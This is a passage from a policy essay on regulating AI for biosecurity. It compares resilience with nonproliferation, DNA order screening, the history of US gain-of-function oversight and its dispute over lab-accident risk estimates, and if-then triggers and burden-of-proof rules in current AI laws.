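| Law requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publicly funded outbreak detection | Yes | Only as taxpayers | No |

The three features don't distinguish a ban on open models passed by Congress from the screening law, although Kapoor and Narayanan support better screening and argue against restricting open models. DNA suppliers are no more responsible for bioterrorism than AI developers are. The difference is that screening affects a small industry, while a ban would affect everyone who uses open models. Kapoor and Narayanan also say that a restriction is harder to justify when a milder alternative exists, and their argument depends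 more on this point than on the three features.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

Their milder alternative is resilience, society's capacity to block, withstand and recover from attacks, whatever tools the attackers use. They contrast it with nonproliferation, the effort to limit who can obtain a dangerous capability.

Nuclear nonproliferation has needed a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It was enforceable because bombs require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. The main techniques are public, and the two think the most capable models are at most a few months ahead of what anyone can get. To preserve even that lead, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then perhaps online access to models and the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters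 of AI nonproliferation to say in advance how far they would go.

They also point to encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main model for resilience is cybersecurity. For years anyone has been able to download tools that find software flaws far faster than people can. Attackers used these tools, but defenders gained more because they knew their own systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that computer security had some bad periods, including one in which 15-year-olds took down major shopping sites.

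This comparison is weaker for biology, where a bad period could mean an epidemic. A software company can send out a fix overnight, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. Delaying the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months could therefore be more useful in biology, if governments used the time. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, since they say evaluating models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

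Resilience also depends on Congress providing money and agencies cooperating, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the federal government is not good at this. Participants in discussions summarized by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) similarly complained that responsibility for biosecurity is split among agencies, jurisdictions and private companies. Harvard's Belfer Center finds that outbreak detection is still too reactive and suggests measures such as monitoring wastewater and sequencing genetic material from many sources. These defenses may make restrictions on AI models unnecessary, but only once they exist.

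The two strategies can also work together. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers general-purpose AI models and DNA screening in one chapter on prevention, followed by chapters on detection, attribution, response and resilience. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) calls for at least as much attention to how AI can improve biosecurity as to how AI threatens it.

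### Screening DNA orders

DNA screening has the broadest support of any measure in this dispute. Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Companies that screen orders check whether the requested sequence resembles that of a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. These checks work the same way whether the customer learned what to order from a chatbot or a textbook.

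The US government has promoted screening mainly through its own spending. The Biden administration's 2024 framework told recipients of federal research money to buy from suppliers that screen, but it did not cover privately funded buyers. President Trump ordered a revision in May 2025, and Ball, then working at the White House, helped make the rules easier to enforce. In January 2026 Amodei was still calling for a legal mandate. By August there were enough legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues devoted an appendix to them.

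Anyone who wants evidence before restricting AI models should also ask how well screening works. The MIT study is not encouraging, since nearly every supplier filled a dangerous order. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest having trusted experts try to get through the safeguards, which would help answer that question. However, weaker evidence can justify screening, because it is much less burdensome than a ban on open models and would also help against attackers who never used AI.

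### How Ball's position changed

Ball's support for screening goes back to *AI Biorisk*, an early 2024 post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He complained that prominent papers supported their warnings by citing other papers that had no evidence either, and that Anthropic would not publish the research behind its claims. He doubted that a language model trained on the internet would help an attacker much more than the internet itself, and cited the RAND study, which had just found no significant effect.

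Ball also thought AI models were the wrong thing to control. Software spreads as easily as other knowledge, and terrorists would ignore any licensing rules. To keep capable models away from them, a government would have to remove models, tools and scientific data from the internet, which he thought would take something like China's Great Firewall. Laboratories and DNA synthesis machines are physical and specialized, so a government can regulate them while limiting speech and research far less. He proposed compulsory screening, export controls on synthesis equipment, and identity checks on customers of cloud labs, automated laboratories that people operate remotely.

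Later trials count against his doubts about language models for written work, since novices and biologists with doctorates both did better with models than with the internet alone. The evidence better supports his point about physical obstacles, because AI made no detectable difference to how many novices completed the core laboratory tasks. The enforcement problem also remains for models with published weights, though a company can still filter a model it runs itself.

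In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or more. He still opposed large regulatory steps because early rules tend to stay in place even when they are based on wrong guesses. For instance, future models might handle new tasks by processing far more text at once, or they might learn continuously by changing their own weights. Continuous learning would create very different risks, and a law written now could assume the wrong approach. He also feared that groups whose jobs AI threatened would take over a regulator created to prevent catastrophes.

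Ball is willing to bet his own money on his view of the future, but he wants much more confidence before recommending a policy that affects millions of people. He said that being 60% or 70% sure is not enough. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, compared this to a doctor who recommends one thing to patients and would choose another for herself. Ball replied that he distrusts his own intuitions and thinks everyone should distrust theirs.

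His rule is reasonable for detailed predictions about how AI will develop, but less helpful for tail risks. Someone can be very confident that the yearly risk of an engineered epidemic is at least one in 10,000 without being confident that an epidemic will happen. Whether that risk justifies a restriction depends on the restriction's drawbacks and how much it reduces the risk.

Ball makes an exception for well-defined threats. His best example is quantum computing. Mathematicians know how a powerful quantum computer would break today's encryption, so governments are right to adopt replacements before anyone builds one. He considers biosecurity another area for early action, although the threat is less precisely defined.

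He also changed his mind about one kind of AI law. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from advanced models, though late amendments reduced his objections. About a month later, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. Ball concluded that superhuman mathematics and coding were close, and in 2025 he supported the bill's milder successor, SB 53. He also attributed the change to better understanding between himself and SB 1047's supporters. No AI catastrophe had happened in the meantime, so for a modest law he accepted evidence of rapidly advancing capabilities without waiting for evidence of harm.

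On biological misuse, he now wanted safeguards on the models as well as DNA screening, customer checks, disease surveillance, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccine production. He recalled people in government saying that they had no 100% solutions, only a series of 95% ones. Three independent defenses that each stopped 95% of attacks would let through one attack in 8,000. Imperfect measures can therefore be worth combining, although real defenses are not independent, since an attacker skilled enough to beat one may well beat the next.

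In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, from May 2026, Ball described himself as a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy. He is skeptical of existential risk and opposes pauses and bans on AI development. But in a reply to Representative Don Beyer in the comments on Hyperdimensional, he made biology the one exception, writing that it is "plausible to imagine" AI designing a weapon that could wipe out humanity. He added that the risk of lesser catastrophes is enough for him to support strong biosecurity protections. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* notes that although Ball has said he opposes almost all AI regulation, he and Ben Buchanan, a Biden administration adviser on AI, published an op-ed earlier in 2026 calling for guardrails against catastrophic risk.

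Ball has also worked with Fathom, a nonprofit that wants government-licensed private bodies to inspect AI developers. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, a response to a recent post by Ball, Stout (2026) criticized this type of proposal. Inspectors paid by developers might go easy on them, as critics say credit-rating agencies did with banks. Stout would focus on access to specific dangerous capabilities, perhaps with identity checks for the most sensitive ones. This would leave most users alone, but it requires a company that can see who is using the model, and no company can do that once someone has downloaded the weights.

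### The risk of improvising

Ball told 80,000 Hours that democratic governments are meant to react to events. The response to Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 showed one drawback of this approach. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that companies with early access warned that the model could undermine the security of critical infrastructure, and that Trump administration officials then showed interest in clamping down. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect future AI risks to be harder to handle with improvised measures. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* recommends building the means to assess biological capabilities before a model causes similar alarm.

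Amodei grants that the skeptics had a point. In his June 2026 essay, he wrote that good policy had been hard to design while nobody knew what form AI's effects would take, so Anthropic had concentrated on measures that kept options open. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) develops this approach into a full strategy, in which the government regulates little in the short term while building its capacity to act.

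This preparation should appeal to Kapoor and Narayanan as well, because a government with no tests or legal procedures ready might respond to an alarming result by banning a model through an emergency order. Such an order would probably have all three features they warn about.

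## Gain-of-function oversight as a precedent for AI rules

Governments have already had a version of this argument over gain-of-function research, which involves experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. Most of this work is routine, but the disputed experiments could make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Since 2011 the US government has twice halted funding for such experiments and has repeatedly changed who must justify them.

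### How the burden moved

In 2011, two teams tried to publish experiments on H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin and Tokyo had made versions that could spread between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. The teams hoped to learn which genetic changes to look for in wild viruses. Both had funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*.

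Neither team had needed to pass a special review of what its virus might do. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* recounts that a federal advisory board stepped in only at publication, when it asked for a delay to examine whether the details could help someone make a weapon. By then the viruses existed, and the board had to justify withholding anything. Both papers came out in 2012.

That January, influenza researchers had announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They were accountable to no one else for it, and they resumed work about a year later. The month after they resumed, the government issued new rules, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. One let health officials fund this kind of H5N1 experiment only if researchers could not answer the same question with a safer method.

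In 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples. That October, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Scientists had to wait for a new policy even if they could show that their project was safe, unless the head of an agency found the work urgently necessary for public health or national security. Officials expected to finish the policy in less than a year, but it took them more than three.

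The framework that ended the pause in December 2017 required researchers to convince a government panel that the benefits of an experiment justified its risks and that no safer method would work as well. But the agency that wanted to fund the work chose which proposals the panel saw, and it sent only a handful. A 2024 policy required special review for more studies, as Science reported in *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). It also made scientists and their institutions responsible for identifying those studies. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist and longtime critic of the earlier rules, gave the new policy an A minus, but he told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the public would still learn too little about the research under review.

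President Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy on May 5, 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect. His order also suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. Some experts thought the wording was so vague that it could stop fairly safe studies, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The order allowed 120 days to write the new policy, but it took more than 14 months.

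The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. For work that might fall under the ban, the lead scientist must say so in writing, and the scientist's institution must certify the application and help weigh the risks and benefits. An independent review body then advises the funding agency on whether the work is outside the ban. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements declaring that a project raises no concern. A scientist or institution can lose up to five years of federal funding over a false statement.

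The policy also gives reviewers a standard of proof. Research has dangerous potential if experts would expect a dangerous outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", but not if they think the outcome is highly unlikely, even if technically possible. Reviewers could interpret "non-trivial" in many ways. Lipsitch said the policy could prove too permissive or too restrictive (in an article excerpted by SEJ as *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology (2026) warned that the policy's broad categories would impede the response to future outbreaks.

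The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance, due by mid-January 2027, and the review body is in place. Both halts have lasted far longer than planned. A pause on AI releases until the evidence improves would likely also overrun, because officials have little reason to hurry once researchers carry the burden of proof.

Purely computational research, even if it designs new biological agents, is exempt from the ban unless it involves a foreign country or organization of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make such an agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy sets up a group to monitor AI in biology but does not ban using AI in hazardous projects.

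### The same accident records, two estimates

During the 2014 pause, both sides estimated the chance that a laboratory accident would start a pandemic. They used the same federal records, but their estimates differed by a factor of about 40 million.

Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, supported the pause. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), they based their risk estimate on four staff infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. In models, an infection with a transmissible flu virus had a 5% to 60% chance of spreading worldwide. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each laboratory-year. They estimated that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The lower figure looks like a mistake,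 because their inputs (at least 24% of 7 billion people infected, of whom 1% die) give about 17 million.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier replied that this ignored the precautions at his own laboratory, where ten people had access. He estimated that a worker there would catch a virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby responded in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015). The table breaks down the gap.

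| Fouchier's adjustment | Reduces the risk by a factor of | Lipsitch and Inglesby's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses, and only ten workers | About 14 | Finding no cases in a limited record does not prove a low rate |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | About 3 | The accident records already include many vaccinated workers |
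| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | The records already reflect prompt treatment too |
| Treated, vaccinated staff shed less virus | 100 | Probably 5 to 8, if the drugs and vaccine work |
| Quarantine | 100 | It works only if someone notices the exposure |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | The experiments were supposed to reveal the threat to people |

Three of these factors, the 10 and the two 100s, together contribute a factor of 100,000 to the 40 million. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured how well each precaution worked. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the precautions fail independently, but one mistake can defeat several. In the three CDC mishaps that Lipsitch and Inglesby cite, staff moved dangerous material from a high-containment laboratory to another laboratory because they wrongly thought it was safe. Vaccinating the high-containment staff would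 not protect the people who received the material.

The higher estimate has weaknesses too. The records cover both many kinds of pathogen and laboratories with different safety levels, and Lipsitch and Inglesby acknowledged that better containment might make their figures too high.

Their best argument is that a calculation producing a tiny probability may be wrong. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that Fouchier's reasoning fails and the true risk is 0.01% a year, the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. That possibility alone adds a risk of one in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times Fouchier's figure. An AI developer would have the same problem if it multiplied the success rates of its filters, account checks and DNA screening to show that an attack was almost impossible.

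NIH commissioned a fuller assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the total yearly chance that an accident in such research in the United States would cause a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. That is far closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate than to Fouchier's, but the top of the range is 50 times the bottom.

Before the assessment was finished, Daniel Rozell of Stony Brook University predicted that it would not resolve the dispute. He argued in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* that the two sides disagreed about what counted as evidence. Critics thought the CDC mishaps showed that safety procedures fail, while Fouchier considered them irrelevant to his laboratory. Fouchier told a 2014 symposium that he preferred "no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make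 no sense". Scientists also could not yet predict a virus's behavior from its genes, which critics took to mean that the experiments had little practical value and supporters saw as the reason to do them.

In its 2017 framework, the government put the burden of proof on researchers, who had to persuade a panel, but it set no maximum acceptable probability of harm.

### How far the analogy goes

Gain-of-function research and AI in biology have a good deal in common. The same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons, nobody can reverse a pandemic, and there are few past events to learn from. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds a small but clear risk from laboratory accidents and a risk from weapons development that is hard to quantify.

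In both fields, reviewers also depend on information from the people they review. Fouchier's estimate relied on details of his laboratory, and Lipsitch and Inglesby complained that outsiders could not evaluate such claims without open reporting of incidents. Review under the 2026 policy still begins with the scientist's own statement, much as outside assessments of an AI model usually begin with the developer's system card.

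Lipsitch and Inglesby also argued that Fouchier could not play down the risk of ferret-adapted viruses without playing down the benefit of studying them, because if they pose little danger to people, they also reveal less about which wild viruses to fear. Similarly, a company that sells a model as an expert virology assistant will struggle to argue that it would be of little use to an attacker.

A funding agency can refuse money to a named experiment without stopping the rest of biology. The 2014 pause affected about 18 NIH projects. Lipsitch and Inglesby could ask whether the same money would achieve more if spent on safer influenza research, and a panel could try to answer. Nobody can make that comparison for a general-purpose model with millions of users, most of whom never ask about pathogens. A panel could more easily ask whether the public needs a model's full virology abilities, which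 is roughly what companies decide when they filter those abilities.

Private investors pay for most advanced AI models, so withholding research grants would not stop a release. Grant conditions also miss privately funded work in biology. The 2026 policy acknowledges that ending all dangerous gain-of-function research would take new legislation, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* criticizes screening rules for the same gap. American rules also cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing a model's weights.

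The risks also differ. Lipsitch and Inglesby mainly estimated the risk of accidents among known workers in registered laboratories, and some records of such accidents exist. The risk from AI depends on how many strangers would attempt an attack, and there is almost no data on that.

Laboratory oversight is a better model for the parts of AI development that resemble an experiment, with an identifiable applicant and a stated purpose, such as access to pathogen data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, named after laboratory biosafety levels. Level 0 would cover the vast majority of biological data and carry no restrictions. Level 4 would cover data on what makes viruses with pandemic potential more dangerous than their natural forms. For the most sensitive data, approved researchers would send their code to a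 secure computer system and receive only checked results. The burden would fall on the person requesting the data, and ordinary users of AI models would notice no change.

There is some evidence that this would work, since two biological AI models trained without certain viral data did worse on tasks involving those viruses. However, Bloomfield and colleagues note that some models predict from genetic sequences alone how well a virus will thrive, without the laboratory results that the higher levels mainly protect. If more models can do this, the levels would need revision. The proposal concentrates on new data because nobody can withdraw what is already public. It would lift its restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak.

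An August 2026 RAND report led by Guerra also recommends tiered access. Owens (2026) points out in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that restricting public data could slow science, but Guerra thinks governments could fund large new datasets for medicine while limiting access to the few that would be most useful for causing harm.

### Where AI laws put the burden

Scientists need approval before starting a risky federally funded project. None of the four main laws that apply, or soon will, to advanced AI models in the United States and the European Union requires a company to get approval before releasing a model.

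| Law | Duty to disclose | Duty to show safety before release |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | None |
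| EU AI Act | Give regulators technical documents and report serious incidents | Assess and reduce systemic risks, but no approval needed |

The three state laws mostly contain what Casper and colleagues call process rules. Under SB 53, which Ball supported, a company writes its own framework and chooses its own danger thresholds. The state can penalize a company for breaking its commitments, but not for how modest they are. Audits should make it harder for a company to misreport what it does, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes them as a first for a state law. But they happen once a year, while companies release models every few months.

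In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that prohibited releasing a model if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the prohibition. Even under the bill, the state would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable.

The EU has the most demanding law of the four. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must reduce systemic risks, which include help with biological weapons. Companies that signed the accompanying code of practice also promised to release a model only if they judged its risks acceptable, and to send regulators a report explaining why. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. But the company first decides whether the risks are acceptable, and the Commission has to justify overruling it.

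All four laws let a company release a model even if tests cannot show whether it gives dangerous uplift, but a federal agency with the same doubts about a pathogen experiment could refuse to fund it.

### Deciding in advance

If-then rules are a middle option between these arrangements. They are commitments to take a stated measure if a stated sign of danger appears. People who disagree about the present risk may still agree on what would change their minds.

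The National Academies recommended an if-then strategy in a 2025 report on AI in the life sciences. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) quotes the recommendation, which assigns the work to the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed). If researchers collect a certain kind of dataset, officials should watch for AI models with a related ability. If such models appear, officials should watch for attempts to misuse them. Nearly every "then" is an instruction to monitor or assess something, so a false alarm would waste officials' time but would not stop any research. However, the recommendation does not specify what would justify a restriction.

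Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, wants triggers that lead to action. *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) describes a night in 2023 when H5N1 infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. The national security adviser asked whether to alert the president. Panjabi advised waiting because the data did not show sustained spread between people, which his team had agreed beforehand would be the trigger.

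He proposes three triggers for AI:

- someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require expert judgment;
- somebody orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory;
- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work.

He pairs the triggers, in order, with independent testing of models before release, tools for tracing AI-designed sequences, and wider screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories. Governments would have to adopt the first two measures before any trigger occurred, because they are needed to detect the triggers, and this makes his plan more precautionary than it first appears.

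People could also disagree about whether a trigger had been met. In the novice laboratory trial, participants with AI grew cells sooner than those without it, but did not complete the core tasks at a higher rate. Supporters of restrictions could call this a substantial reduction in the experience needed, which opponents could dispute. One of the National Academies' triggers is an AI model that could "predictably generate" a new virus able to replicate. The AI-designed viruses that prompted Guerra's warning might meet this trigger, depending on how often a design must work to count as predictable.

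In Panjabi's Cambodian example, public officials chose the trigger and could check it against hospital data. For AI, companies hold most of the evidence. As Panjabi complains, the voluntary accord that President Trump and several AI companies signed in October 2026 also leaves those companies largely free to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. A body like the one in the 2026 pathogen policy, whose members must have no conflicts of interest, would be more credible than the companies if it could see their test results and commission its own trials.

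It would also need instructions for an unclear result, since these would determine whether the developer or the government carried the burden.
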